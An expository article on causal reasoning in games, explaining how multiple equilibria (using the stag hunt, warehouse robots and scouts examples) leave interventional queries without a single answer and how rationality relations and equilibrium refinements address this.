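# Multiple equilibria and rationality relations in causal reasoning about games

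## Games, equilibria and causal models: the background

Game theory studies situations in which each agent's payoff depends on the choices of others as well as its own. Causal inference studies the effects of changing part of a system from outside. The two fields meet when people can change their behaviour in response to an intervention, such as a government raising a tax or an employer changing a bonus. To work out the effect, an analyst needs an account of how those people will behave. Game theory usually provides one in the form of an equilibrium, a combination of choices that no agent has reason to abandon alone. Many games have several equilibria. The analyst then has several possible descriptions of behaviour both before and after the change, and the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on which pair is right.

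Researchers have two main ways of dealing with multiple equilibria. A rationality relation specifies, for one decision, which ways of choosing are acceptable given the rest of the game. A selection function goes further by picking one equilibrium or assigning probabilities to several. Both rely on a few definitions from game theory and causal modelling.

### A game in table form

A game in table form consists of a set of agents (often called players), a set of strategies for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of strategies. The agents choose without seeing one another's choices.

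The stag hunt is a standard example. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who lie in wait for a deer, any one of whom would leave his post if a hare came within reach. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, attached payoffs to the story for two hunters. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3, whatever the other does. Writing h for the value of the hare gives a family of games, one for each value of h:

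| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, h |
| Hunter 1 hunts hare | h, 0 | h, h |

The first number in each cell is Hunter 1's payoff and the second is Hunter 2's.

"Hunt stag" and "hunt hare" are pure strategies, in which the agent takes one action with certainty. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, for instance "hunt stag with probability 0.6 and hare with probability 0.4". When agents use mixed strategies, each evaluates a strategy by its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

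A best response is a strategy that gives an agent the highest expected payoff, given what the others are doing. Suppose Hunter 2 hunts stag with probability p. Hunter 1's expected payoff is then 4p from hunting stag and h from hunting hare. With Skyrms's h = 3, stag is the better choice when p is above 3/4 and hare when p is below it. Skyrms points out that a cautious hunter, who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either, would therefore hunt hare, since stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare a certain payoff of 3. At exactly p = 3/4 the expected payoffs are equal, so both pure strategies and every mixture of them are best responses. A best response therefore need not be unique, which causes problems later on.

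A single decision-maker can simply look for the best choice. In a game, *Game Theoretic Analysis* (Leyton-Brown and Wright) observes, the best strategy depends on the strategies of the other agents, who are solving the same problem at the same time. The usual way to resolve this circularity is Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each agent such that none gains by changing its own alone, so every agent is playing a best response to the rest. The concept goes back to Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). Earlier theory had dealt mainly with two-person zero-sum games, while Nash's definition applies to any number of players and any payoffs. Every game with finitely many agents and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium if agents may randomize over their strategies.

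To test whether a combination of strategies is an equilibrium, we check whether any agent could gain by changing only their own strategy. If Hunter 1 hunts stag while Hunter 2 hunts hare, Hunter 1 gets 0 and could have had 3, so this is not an equilibrium. If both hunt stag, either hunter would drop from 4 to 3 by switching, so this is an equilibrium. With h = 3, both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. The test does not explain how the hunters came to play a given combination. Skyrms makes the same complaint about the theory of rational choice in general. For a pair of hare hunters to become stag hunters, each must change its belief about what the other will do, and the theory does not explain how or why that would happen.

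A strict equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each agent would lose by any change to its own strategy. Both hunting stag is a strict equilibrium when h = 3, because a hunter who switches to hare loses 1. If a hare were worth 4, both hunting stag would still be a Nash equilibrium, since nobody would gain by switching, but it would not be strict. An equilibrium in which some agent mixes is never strict, because an agent is willing to mix between two actions only if they give it the same payoff, and it could then switch to either one without losing anything.

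### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables and a rule for how each one gets its value. Exogenous variables come from outside the model and have a probability distribution over their values. Each endogenous variable is a function of other variables in the model and its exogenous input. The model's graph has an arrow from each input to the variable that depends on it, and in the standard case the graph has no cycles.

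A greenhouse with one seedling is an example of a causal model without strategic choices. Each day is sunny (S = 1) or dull (S = 0) with equal probability. A sensor turns a lamp on (L = 1) when the day is dull and off (L = 0) when it is sunny, so L = 1 − S. The seedling grows by G = 2S + L + E millimetres, where E is its vigour that day, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the weather. Weather and vigour are determined outside the model, and the two equations then determine the lamp's state and the seedling's growth.

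Three kinds of query make sense in such a model. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) presents them as the rungs of a "causal hierarchy" taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where each rung requires stronger assumptions than the one below.

To predict is to work out what to expect given an observation. When the lamp is on, the day must be dull, so expected growth is 0 + 1 + ½ = 1.5 mm. When the lamp is off, expected growth is 2 + 0 + ½ = 2.5 mm. Someone who looked only at the gardener's records would conclude that the lamp is bad for seedlings.

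An intervention sets a variable from outside the model and is written with the do-operator. To evaluate do(L = 1), one deletes the function that normally determines L, puts the constant 1 in its place and leaves every other function alone. In the graph, this removes the arrow from weather to lamp. The lamp is now independent of the weather, which is sunny half the time, so expected growth is 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5 mm. Under do(L = 0) it is 1.5 mm, so the lamp adds a millimetre. The records misleadingly show less growth with the lamp on, because the sensor lit it on exactly the days when the seedling was short of sun.

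A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose the lamp was on today and the seedling grew 2 mm, and we want to know how much it would have grown with the lamp off. Pearl's method has three steps. Abduction uses the evidence to update beliefs about the exogenous variables. The lamp was on, so the day was dull, and growth of 2 mm then requires E = 1. Action performs the intervention, here do(L = 0). Prediction runs the altered model with the updated exogenous values, which gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 mm. This differs from the 1.5 mm that do(L = 0) gives for an arbitrary day, because here we used the evidence to infer what the day and the seedling were like.

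Counterfactuals need the functions themselves. For the other two queries a causal Bayesian network is enough, which is a graph of causal arrows with a probability distribution for each variable given the variables that point into it. (A plain Bayesian network has the same form, but its arrows need only get the probabilities right, so it supports predictions and nothing more.)

Each of these greenhouse queries has exactly one answer. The functions and the distribution over the exogenous variables determine it, because we can work through the variables in order, from weather to lamp to growth.

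### Influence diagrams for several agents

A structural model needs a rule for every variable. The description of the stag hunt gives the hunters' options and preferences but no rule for what they do, so it is not yet a structural model.

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, proposed a graph for modeling games. A multi-agent influence diagram has three kinds of variables. Chance variables behave like the variables of a Bayesian network and come with their probabilities. Decision variables each belong to one agent and have no distribution until the agents choose. Utility variables give the agents' payoffs as functions of the variables that point into them. An arrow into a decision variable means that the agent knows the value at the tail of the arrow when it decides.

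In their example, Alice is thinking of building a patio, which would be worth more to her with a view of the sea, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's garden blocks the view. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who would make the tree less likely to die over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build the patio. She knows whether a doctor came but cannot observe the tree's health directly. The tree's sickness and death are chance variables, while poisoning the tree, calling the doctor and building the patio are decisions.

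In such a diagram, each agent chooses decision rules, which give the probability of each action given what the agent observes. Bob's rule for the doctor consists of two numbers, the probability that he calls if the tree looks sick and the probability that he calls if it does not. A policy profile contains one decision rule for every decision in the game. As Koller and Milch note, a decision rule has the same form as the conditional probabilities of a chance variable. A policy profile therefore turns the diagram into an ordinary Bayesian network, from which one can calculate every agent's expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own decision rules.

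Koller and Milch also asked which decision rules an agent needs to know to choose well. Alice cannot judge whether poisoning is worthwhile without knowing how Bob will respond to a sick tree, so her decision "strategically relies" on his. Bob's decision does not rely on hers, because he sees whether the tree is sick, and once he knows that, how it became sick makes no difference to whether it will die. This gives an order for solving the game one decision at a time, starting with Bob's. When two agents move at the same time and both decisions affect both payoffs, each decision relies on the other and no such order exists.

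The stag hunt is of this latter kind. Its diagram has two decision variables, D1 and D2, two utility variables, U1 and U2, and no chance variables, with an arrow from each decision to each utility. The decisions have no arrow between them because neither hunter sees what the other does before choosing. Each hunter's decision rule is therefore a single number, the probability of hunting stag.

### Causal games and mechanism variables

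Koller and Milch designed multi-agent influence diagrams to represent games compactly and to find equilibria, and the arrows between chance variables need not represent causal relations. Hammond and colleagues add that requirement by defining a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever decision rules the agents adopt. A structural causal game adds exogenous variables, so that fixing the decision rules gives a structural causal model, which also supports counterfactuals.

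With a policy profile in place, the do-operator works just as in the greenhouse. If both hunters' rule is to hunt hare, then do(D1 = stag) leaves Hunter 1 with 0 and Hunter 2 with h, as before. But the diagram cannot show how a change in h, such as a rise in the price of hares, could affect what the hunters do, because its arrows run only from decisions to payoffs.

Hammond and colleagues give every variable in the game an additional parent, called its mechanism variable. The value of a mechanism variable is a decision rule if its child is a decision, and otherwise the parameters of the chance event or payoff. The graph that includes the mechanism variables is called the mechanised graph of the game.

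For the stag hunt, this adds four mechanism variables. Π1 and Π2 hold the two hunters' decision rules, and Θ1 and Θ2 hold the numbers in their payoffs, including h. (A change in the value of a hare for both hunters changes both Θ1 and Θ2.) Each mechanism variable has an arrow to the variable it governs, so arrows run from Π1 to D1, Π2 to D2, Θ1 to U1 and Θ2 to U2. Arrows among the mechanism variables themselves record what each hunter takes into account in choosing a rule. If the hunters play best responses, Π1 receives an arrow from Θ1, because Hunter 1's best choice depends on Hunter 1's payoffs, and another from Π2, because it also depends on how likely Hunter 2 is to hunt stag. Π1 receives no arrow from Θ2, because Hunter 2's payoffs matter to Hunter 1 only through what Hunter 2 does, which Π2 already contains. Likewise, Π2 receives arrows from Θ2 and Π1 but not from Θ1.

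So Π1 points to Π2 and Π2 points back to Π1. Because of this loop, which the greenhouse example did not have, the variables cannot be solved in order, since each hunter's rule depends on the other's. One has to look for pairs of rules that fit each other, and there may be more than one pair. The parameters Θ1 and Θ2 take the values that the game specifies, which Hammond and colleagues assume all agents know. For Π1 and Π2, however, the modeller must use rationality relations to specify how agents choose.

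The loop also departs from ordinary causal modelling, which usually assumes that mechanisms are independent of one another. Rewiring the lamp does not change how a seedling uses light, but raising the price of hares may well change how a hunter decides. Hammond and colleagues point out that games violate the assumption for this reason.

### Interventions that agents know about and interventions that they do not

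It therefore matters whether agents learn of an intervention in time to adapt. A pre-policy intervention is one that agents know of before they choose their decision rules; a post-policy intervention comes after they have chosen. In Hammond and colleagues' example, a firm sees whether an applicant went to university but not whether the applicant is hard-working or lazy. Suppose a lottery now decides who goes. A firm that fixed its hiring rule without knowing of the lottery keeps treating a degree as it did before. A firm that knew of the lottery will realise that a degree no longer indicates temperament, and with the example's payoffs and half of all applicants hard-working, it does best to hire everyone. In the mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism variable and can affect other decision rules, while a post-policy intervention acts on an ordinary variable and leaves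 all the rules unchanged. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the scheme to interventions that only some agents see.

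## Why several equilibria leave a causal question without a single answer

Suppose the value of a hare in the stag hunt falls from h = 3 to h = 1, and both hunters learn this before deciding what to hunt. How does the fall change the probability that they hunt a stag together? The hunters know the payoffs exactly, but the question has no single answer because each of the two games has three equilibria.

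### The stag hunt before and after a price change

At h = 3, there are two strict equilibria, one in which both hunters hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4, leaving the other indifferent. The probability that both hunt stag is then 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. No other equilibrium exists, because the only best response for a hunter who is certain of what the other will do is to do the same.

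At h = 1 the two strict equilibria remain, but hunting stag is now as good as hunting hare when the other hunter hunts stag with probability 1/4. In the mixed equilibrium each hunter therefore hunts stag with probability 1/4, and both do so with probability 1/16.

Because the hunters can adapt, they may play any equilibrium of the new game, whichever one they played in the old. The effect of the price change is the probability of a joint stag hunt afterwards minus the probability before:

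| | After: both stag (1) | After: both hare (0) | After: mix (1/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: both stag (1) | 0 | −1 | −15/16 |
| Before: both hare (0) | +1 | 0 | +1/16 |
| Before: mix (9/16) | +7/16 | −9/16 | −1/2 |

The effect can be anything from a complete switch to stag to a complete switch away from it. Comparing the two mixed equilibria gives the strange result that the hunters go after hares more often once hares have lost most of their value. This is because each hunter's probability of hunting stag has to keep the other hunter indifferent, and when a hare is worth less, a smaller chance of company is enough to make the stag equally attractive. Many readers will take this as a reason to distrust the mixed equilibrium, and they may be right. But leaving it out doesn't help much, since the four remaining entries still run from −1 to +1.

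Predicting the effect requires an assumption about how people move from one game to the next, which the payoffs don't supply. One could assume that the hunters carry on as before, so that the effect is zero. This is quite plausible for stag hunters, because the alternative has become worse. It is less clear for hare hunters. Each still does better with a hare, at 1 against 0, if the other keeps to hares. But a hunter now needs only a 1/4 chance that the other will hunt stag to prefer the stag, down from 3/4, so one might expect the pair to switch. (Theories of equilibrium selection make this sort of reasoning precise under the name of risk dominance.)

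Other queries about the same price change also lack a single answer. A hunter's expected payoff is 4 if both hunt stag and h in each of the other two equilibria. The fall in the value of a hare can therefore lower Hunter 1's expected payoff by as much as 3, if the pair switches from stags to hares, or raise it by 1, if the pair switches from hares to stags.

A post-policy change, in which the price falls after the hunters have fixed their decision rules, is easier to handle. The same equilibrium applies with or without the price drop, so the probability of a joint stag hunt stays the same. But Hunter 1's loss still depends on the equilibrium. It is 0 if both hunt stag, 2 if both hunt hare, and 1/2 in the mixed equilibrium, where Hunter 1 takes a hare a quarter of the time.

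In practice, a causal question often has no answer because the data fit several models, each of which would give a different answer. Here a single model with every payoff known allows several answers. Some games don't have this problem. If a hare were worth 5, hunting hare would be best whatever the other hunter did, and if hunting hare had a negative payoff, say h = −1, hunting stag would be. Each of these games has one equilibrium, and changing h from 5 to −1 raises the probability of a joint stag hunt by exactly 1.

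### Coordination, indifference and unused plans

The stag hunt has two strict equilibria because of the loop between the hunters' decision rules, where each rule is right given the other. Neither equilibrium involves ties, so a small change in payoffs doesn't remove the multiplicity, and neither does a stricter account of how a hunter chooses among best responses. Any rationality relation that always allows at least one best response must allow both outcomes, because each hunter has only one best response at each.

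Indifference is a different problem, and it can arise with one agent and no loop. Suppose the greenhouse lamp, which adds a millimetre of growth, is controlled not by a sensor but by a gardener who earns a flat wage and doesn't care about seedlings. Any probability of lighting the lamp is then a best response. If the wage rises, and the gardener lit the lamp with probability q before and q′ after, expected growth changes by q′ − q millimetres, which can be any number from −1 to +1. A penny bonus for lighting the lamp would make lighting it the only best response, but so small a bonus would not settle which equilibrium the hunters play. Hammond and colleagues allow for ties like the gardener's by using a relation where an ordinary causal model would have a function, so an agent's situation may permit several decision rules and need only permit at least one.

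In the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, every decision rule is equally good for Hunter 1, but only one of them, 3/4, leaves the other hunter willing to mix.

An intervention can also create a situation that never arises in equilibrium, and then the answer depends on plans that nobody has had to carry out. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, one warehouse robot fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. A second robot sees which it does and decides whether to patrol. Moving quickly breaks something one time in three. A patrol repairs the damage but costs the second robot 1, and half the time it stops the first robot from completing its order. The first robot gets 5 for a quick order or 2 for a slow one and loses 3 for a breakage, while the second gets 6 if everything ends up in repair. The expected payoffs work out as follows, with the first robot's payoff first:

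| | Second robot patrols | Second robot does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| First robot moves quickly | 1.5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| First robot moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

One equilibrium has the first robot moving quickly and the second patrolling whatever it sees. Patrolling after a slow move is a poor choice for the second robot, which would get 6 by staying put and gets 5. But the slow move never happens, so this part of the rule costs nothing. It need not be a certainty either. Suppose the second robot would patrol after a slow move with probability r. The first robot would then get 2 − r by moving slowly, so it keeps to its quick move as long as r is at least 1/2. There is a whole family of equilibria, one for each r from 1/2 to 1, and an observer would see the same behaviour in all of them. (The game also has equilibria in which the first robot moves slowly.)

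If an intervention forces the first robot to move slowly after both rules are fixed, its expected payoff is 2 − r, which can be anything from 1 to 1.5. No record of past behaviour could narrow this range. The hiring firm's response to a degree is equally undetermined in an equilibrium where no applicant goes to university. If the second robot knows about the intervention in advance, it can be certain of a slow move, so its best response is not to patrol and the first robot gets exactly 2. Off-path behaviour therefore makes an intervention's effect ambiguous when it takes agents by surprise, whereas a choice between strict equilibria causes the most ambiguity when agents have time to adapt.

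### Games with no equilibrium of the required kind

The opposite failure is that no combination of decision rules satisfies all the agents at once. Hammond and colleagues show that this can happen with policy profiles, in which any randomizing at one decision is independent of the randomizing at another. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if agents can randomize, but that result lets an agent settle all its decisions with one random draw.

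This can happen in a small game. Two scouts try to slip past a guard, who can watch either the north gate or the south gate. Each scout picks a gate without knowing the other's choice. The scouts count as one agent with two decisions because they share a payoff. That payoff is 1 if both arrive at the unwatched gate and −1 otherwise, and the guard gets its negative.

If the guard watches one gate more often than the other, the scouts do best by both always going to the less watched gate, and the guard should then move there. If the guard watches each gate half the time, the scouts succeed half the time by settling on one gate. They succeed less often if either of them randomizes, because they may end up at different gates. They therefore settle on one gate again, and the guard should watch it, so no combination of strategies is stable. If the scouts could toss one coin before setting out and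 both follow it, there would be an equilibrium in which they get through half the time.

The question of what would happen if the guard were paid more therefore has no answer within this model. One solution is to assume that agents never forget what they did or knew. Hammond and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in separate decision rules exists under this condition, and they draw on Koller and Milch for a weaker sufficient condition. Two scouts who cannot communicate are like one agent who forgets the first choice before making the second.

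Another option is to require less of the agents. Suppose each scout's rule only has to be best given the other scout's rule and the guard's. Then one rational outcome is for all three to choose between the gates at random with equal probability, and the scouts succeed a quarter of the time. The scouts could do better by changing their rules together, but neither can do better by changing only its own. Whether this game supports any causal claims therefore depends on which rationality relation we use.

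### Why loops matter in causal models

Neither difficulty can arise in an acyclic structural model, because we can work through its variables in order, as in the greenhouse, and find one value for each. An intervention replaces one function with a constant, which removes arrows and adds none, so the altered model is still acyclic and the same argument applies.

When equations form a loop, there is no first variable to start from. Let X and Y be variables that take the values 0 and 1, and consider the equations X = Y and Y = X. They have two solutions, one with both variables at 0 and one with both at 1. These equations give the players' best responses in a stag hunt with pure strategies, where 1 means hunting stag. If the second equation is instead Y = 1 − X, there is no solution. The equations then describe a game in which one player wants to match the other, the other wants to differ, and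 neither may randomize. Each equation still gives exactly one value for each input, so the lack of a solution comes from combining them.

Some loops have a unique solution. For example, if X and Y can take any real value, the equations X = 1 + Y/2 and Y = X/2 are satisfied only by X = 4/3, Y = 2/3. Intervening on a variable inside a loop can also restore a unique answer, because it cuts the loop: do(X = 1) gives Y = 1 in the matching equations and Y = 0 in the pair that had no solution. Intervening on a variable outside the loop can instead create several solutions. Suppose Y = X, while X equals Y if a switch is on and 0 if it is off. With the switch off, both variables are 0. Turning it on restores the matching equations and their two solutions, much as lowering the value of a hare from 5 to 3 turns a game with one equilibrium into a game with three.

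Causal theorists met this problem outside game theory. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, gave axioms for models without loops, for models whose equations always have exactly one solution, and for models with no such restriction. In unrestricted models, a variable may have several possible values after an intervention, or none, so Halpern added statements about what holds in all solutions and about what holds in some solution. For the matching equations, "X = 1" holds in some solution but not in all. For the equations with no solution, every claim about all solutions is trivially true and every claim about some solution is false, so a finding that something happens "in every equilibrium" is informative only if an equilibrium exists.

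Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, examined how much of ordinary causal modelling still holds when models contain cycles. A cyclic model may have no solution or may not determine a single distribution for a query, and its graph may not correctly show which variables affect which. The paper identifies a class of "simple" models without these problems, in which the equations for any subset of the variables have a unique solution once the other variables are given. The stag hunt is not in this class, because the equations for the two hunters' choices have more than one solution.

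A causal model can also be nondeterministic without a loop. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) keeps the graph acyclic but lets an equation return several permitted values for the same inputs. This is enough to model the indifferent gardener, but modelling the hunters' coordination requires a loop.

Games need both cycles and relations, so Hammond and colleagues take their definition of an answer to an interventional query from the theory of cyclic models and replace functions with relations. An answer is then a set with one member for each rational outcome. They contrast this with settable systems, an older causal framework for optimization and equilibrium. There, the modeller specifies a procedure for picking one equilibrium from many, so the model returns a single answer.

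### Causal game theories that assume an equilibrium payoff

More recent theories bring other parts of causal inference into games and leave the choice of equilibrium largely to the user. In *Counterfactual Rationality* (2025), Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim consider agents who can act on instinct, override it with a deliberate choice, or notice their instinct and use it as information. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, hidden circumstances affect both what each prisoner is inclined to do and how severe the punishment is. Deliberate choice leads both to betray each other, for a payoff of −1.9 each. Acting on instinct gives each prisoner 0 if they read their circumstances well and about −2.4 if they misread them, in which case doing the opposite gives 0.

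Each agent must then decide which of these ways of acting to use. Maiti and colleagues model this choice as a further game, the layer selection game, whose strategies are the available ways of acting. Each cell of its payoff table is defined as "a Nash Equilibrium payoff" of the original game with each agent restricted to the way it has chosen. When that restricted game has several equilibria with different payoffs, the cell can be filled in several ways. Maiti and colleagues acknowledge that a game can therefore have more than one layer selection game, and more than one equilibrium of their new kind.

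The paper's Prisoner's Dilemma has only one solution. Eliminating dominated strategies from the full table, which includes all four ways of responding to instinct, leaves only the outcome in which both players act against instinct. But an appendix also uses the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Meeting at the ballet is worth 2 to one and 1 to the other, meeting at the football reverses these payoffs, and missing each other is worth 0 to both. When both deliberate, the game has two strict equilibria and a mixed one worth 2/3 to each. (The paper gives 0.75 for the mixed equilibrium, but its payoffs yield 2/3.) The cell for two deliberating agents could therefore give the ballet lover 2, 1 or 2/3. Suppose that acting on instinct would earn the ballet lover 1.5 against a partner who deliberates. Whether the ballet lover should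 give up deliberation then depends on which of these numbers the analyst puts in the cell.

Their main theorem has the same dependence. According to the theorem, when the layer selection game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, no agent gains by moving alone to a different way of acting. They state this for the equilibrium payoffs "as chosen" in that game, so the theorem compares entries in a single table and does not cover tables that other choices would have produced.

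*Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the theory to games played over several steps. Its layer selection game gives each agent "the Nash equilibrium payoff", as though there were only one equilibrium. In a footnote to a proof about games with changing states, Maiti and Bareinboim advise fixing an equilibrium-selection rule if there are several equilibria, and say that the theorem then holds for the selected one, but they don't propose a particular rule.

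The choice of equilibrium matters in the paper's example, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper names two equilibrium strategies, always defecting and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players average −1.0 per episode and two constant defectors −1.9. Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only if the game has no known last episode, since otherwise a player would gain 0.5 by defecting at the end. In an open-ended game, both equilibria are available. Instinct earns 0 when the prisoners judge their circumstances well and about −2.4 when they judge them badly, so in either equilibrium deliberation is worse than instinct in the first case and better in the second. But the size of the difference depends on the equilibrium. For prisoners with bad judgement, switching from instinct to deliberation gains about 1.4 per episode under tit-for-tat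 and about 0.5 under constant defection.

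## Rationality relations: stating how agents choose

To fill in the cells of a layer selection game, the modeller has to supply an equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues instead have the modeller state, for each decision separately, which decision rules would be acceptable in which circumstances. The equilibria follow from these statements, and there may still be several.

### What a rationality relation is

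In the mechanised graph, the parents of a decision rule variable are the mechanism variables that point into it. For Hunter 1 in the stag hunt, these are Θ1 (the numbers in Hunter 1's payoff) and Π2 (Hunter 2's decision rule). A rationality relation for a decision is a set of pairs, each matching one combination of values for the parents with one decision rule. If the relation contains the pair "a hare is worth 3 and Hunter 2 always hunts stag" and "always hunt stag", then always hunting stag is an acceptable response for Hunter 1 in those circumstances, or what Hammond and colleagues call a rational response.

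The relation has to be serial, meaning that every combination of parent values appears in at least one pair. The agent therefore has at least one acceptable rule however the other agents behave, even in circumstances that occur in no equilibrium but that interventions can bring about.

When the gardener is indifferent, nothing in the game favours any one probability of lighting the lamp. A rationality relation can allow every probability, whereas a function would have to return exactly one decision rule.

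The definition of rationality relations gives only the form of a theory of choice. The modeller has to supply the theory, so "rational" implies little here about how agents choose. Hammond and colleagues note that a modeller could write relations under which every agent acts at random, or every agent picks the action with the lowest expected payoff. They suggest thinking of the relations as fixing the degree of rationality in the game.

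A rational outcome is a policy profile that satisfies every rationality relation, so that each rule is acceptable given the game's parameters and all the other rules. Seriality does not guarantee that a rational outcome exists. For example, if one player wants to match the other's choice, the other wants to differ, and neither may randomize, each has an acceptable reply to every choice, but no pair of choices consists of acceptable replies to each other.

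Interventions that agents know about can change the value of a parent or replace a rationality relation. A fall in the price of hares changes a parent's value and leaves the relations unchanged, while an order to an agent, or a restriction on what it may do, replaces that agent's relation. Hammond and colleagues replace relations in a case study of British home insurance, where firms charge existing customers more than new ones and the regulator proposes to ban the practice. They model the ban by giving each firm a new relation, which allows only pricing rules that ignore whether the customer is already with that firm.

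### The best-response relation in the stag hunt

The most common relation allows a decision rule if no other rule for the same decision would give the agent a higher expected payoff, with every other rule and all the parameters held fixed. In the stag hunt, write p1 and p2 for the probabilities with which the two hunters hunt stag, and let the hare be worth h, somewhere between 0 and 4. Hunter 1 expects 4·p2 from a stag and h from a hare, so the relation is:

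| Hunter 2's probability of hunting stag | Rules the relation allows Hunter 1 |
|---|---|
| p2 below h/4 | p1 = 0 only |
| p2 equal to h/4 | any p1 from 0 to 1 |
| p2 above h/4 | p1 = 1 only |

Hunter 2's relation is the same with the names exchanged. Each hunter's rule is an input to the other's relation, which creates the loop in the mechanised graph. We therefore have to look for pairs of rules that satisfy both relations.

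Take h = 3 and suppose that p2 = 0.6. Hunter 1's relation then allows only p1 = 0. But if Hunter 1 never hunts stag, Hunter 2's relation allows only p2 = 0, which contradicts the 0.6 we started from, so no rational outcome contains p2 = 0.6. The same check works for every value. If p2 is above 3/4, then p1 = 1 and so p2 = 1. If p2 is below 3/4, then p1 = 0 and so p2 = 0. If p2 is exactly 3/4, Hunter 1 may do anything, but Hunter 2 is content with 3/4 only if p1 is also 3/4. This leaves the two strict equilibria and the mixed one. (The steps in the check are steps of a calculation. The hunters are not taking turns.)

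If a landlord makes Hunter 2 hunt stag on 60% of days and Hunter 1 knows it, Hunter 2's choice no longer depends on Hunter 1's. Hunter 2's relation now allows only p2 = 0.6, while Hunter 1's relation is unchanged. The only outcome is that Hunter 1 hunts hare. Hunter 1's relation therefore gives a prediction for a value of p2 that occurs in no equilibrium of the original game.

### Agents with more than one decision

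When each agent makes one decision, the rational outcomes under best response are exactly the Nash equilibria, as Fox (2024) also states in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*. When an agent makes several decisions, the two can differ, because best response considers changes to one decision rule at a time, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires that no agent could gain by changing any number of its rules together.

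A baker can sell her flour for 2 or keep it. If she keeps it, she can bake it into bread worth 3 or let it spoil, which leaves her with nothing. Consider the plan "sell, and if I were to keep it, let it spoil". If she changes only the first part, the flour spoils and she gets 0 instead of 2. If she changes only the second part, she gains nothing, because she has sold the flour. The plan satisfies both best-response relations, but she could get 3 by changing both parts. It is therefore a rational outcome but not a Nash equilibrium, in a game with a single agent who remembers everything.

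Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, distinguish a set of rules that is optimal for some of an agent's decisions while the rest stay fixed from a best response, which must do at least as well as every complete policy the agent could adopt. If no joint change to an agent's rules can improve its policy, no single change can either, so every Nash equilibrium is a rational outcome. The relation may also allow outcomes that are not equilibria, as it did when the scouts randomized separately between two gates.

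### Refinements as stricter or looser relations

The baker's plan fails because it includes a choice that she would never want to carry out. Game theorists rule out such plans by requiring subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of the game that can be solved without knowing what happens elsewhere, and in a subgame perfect equilibrium the agents play an equilibrium in every subgame that some policy profile could reach. The corresponding rationality relation allows a decision rule only if it is a best response in every such subgame that contains the decision. The baker's decision about baking is a subgame, where the relation allows only "bake". Given that, it allows only "keep" at the first decision.

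For the warehouse robots, the relation requires the second robot to patrol after a quick move and only then. This eliminates all equilibria in which it would patrol after a slow move. The first robot would then get 1.5 from moving quickly and 2 from moving slowly, so it moves slowly.

Hammond and colleagues prove that the outcomes of this relation are exactly the subgame perfect equilibria if every agent has sufficient recall, meaning that its own decision rules do not depend on one another in a loop. The baker has sufficient recall, but the scouts do not. Each scout's choice of gate can only be judged together with the other's, so no smaller subgame of their game contains either choice. As a result, the relation still allows the outcome in which all three agents pick gates at random.

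A causal diagram can contain more subgames than the game tree for the same game. Hammond and colleagues vary the hiring example so that the firm cares whether the applicant has a degree and no longer cares about temperament. The firm still cannot see temperament, so no subgame of the tree starts at the firm's decision, and the only subgame is the whole game. In the diagram, temperament has no arrow to the firm's payoff, so the firm's choice after seeing a degree is a subgame. In one equilibrium, nobody studies because the firm would turn graduates away, even though it would profit from hiring one. Requiring optimal play in every subgame rules out this equilibrium in the diagram but not in the tree.

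Trembling-hand perfection requires a rule to remain a best response when the other agents make occasional mistakes. Hammond and colleagues define it for whole policy profiles. A profile qualifies if it is the limit of equilibria of versions of the game in which every action must have some small minimum probability, as those minimums shrink to zero. A relation for a single decision can impose nearly the same condition. It allows a rule if the other agents' actual rules are the limit of some sequence of rules that give every action positive probability, and the rule is a best response to every member of that sequence. This relation is serial, because an agent has finitely many pure rules and at least one of them must be a best response infinitely often along any such sequence.

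For two agents with one decision each, the relation's outcomes are the trembling-hand equilibria. With three agents, it can also admit outcomes that are not trembling-hand equilibria. The original definition requires the same sequence of mistakes to justify every agent's rule. Under this relation, the first agent may justify its rule by supposing that the third makes one mistake more often than another, while the second agent supposes the reverse.

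Hammond and colleagues use the robots to illustrate the difference from subgame perfection. They give the first robot a payoff of 2 when a quick move meets a patrol, although the rewards they state for the example yield 1.5. With 2, the first robot is indifferent between moving quickly and moving slowly, so a slow move is subgame perfect. If the second robot errs with a small probability ε after a quick move and ε′ after a slow one, a quick move is worth 2 + 2ε, because a missed patrol helps the first robot, and a slow move is worth 2 − ε′. Only the quick move is then optimal. With 1.5 there is no tie, and the slow move remains optimal when the errors are small.

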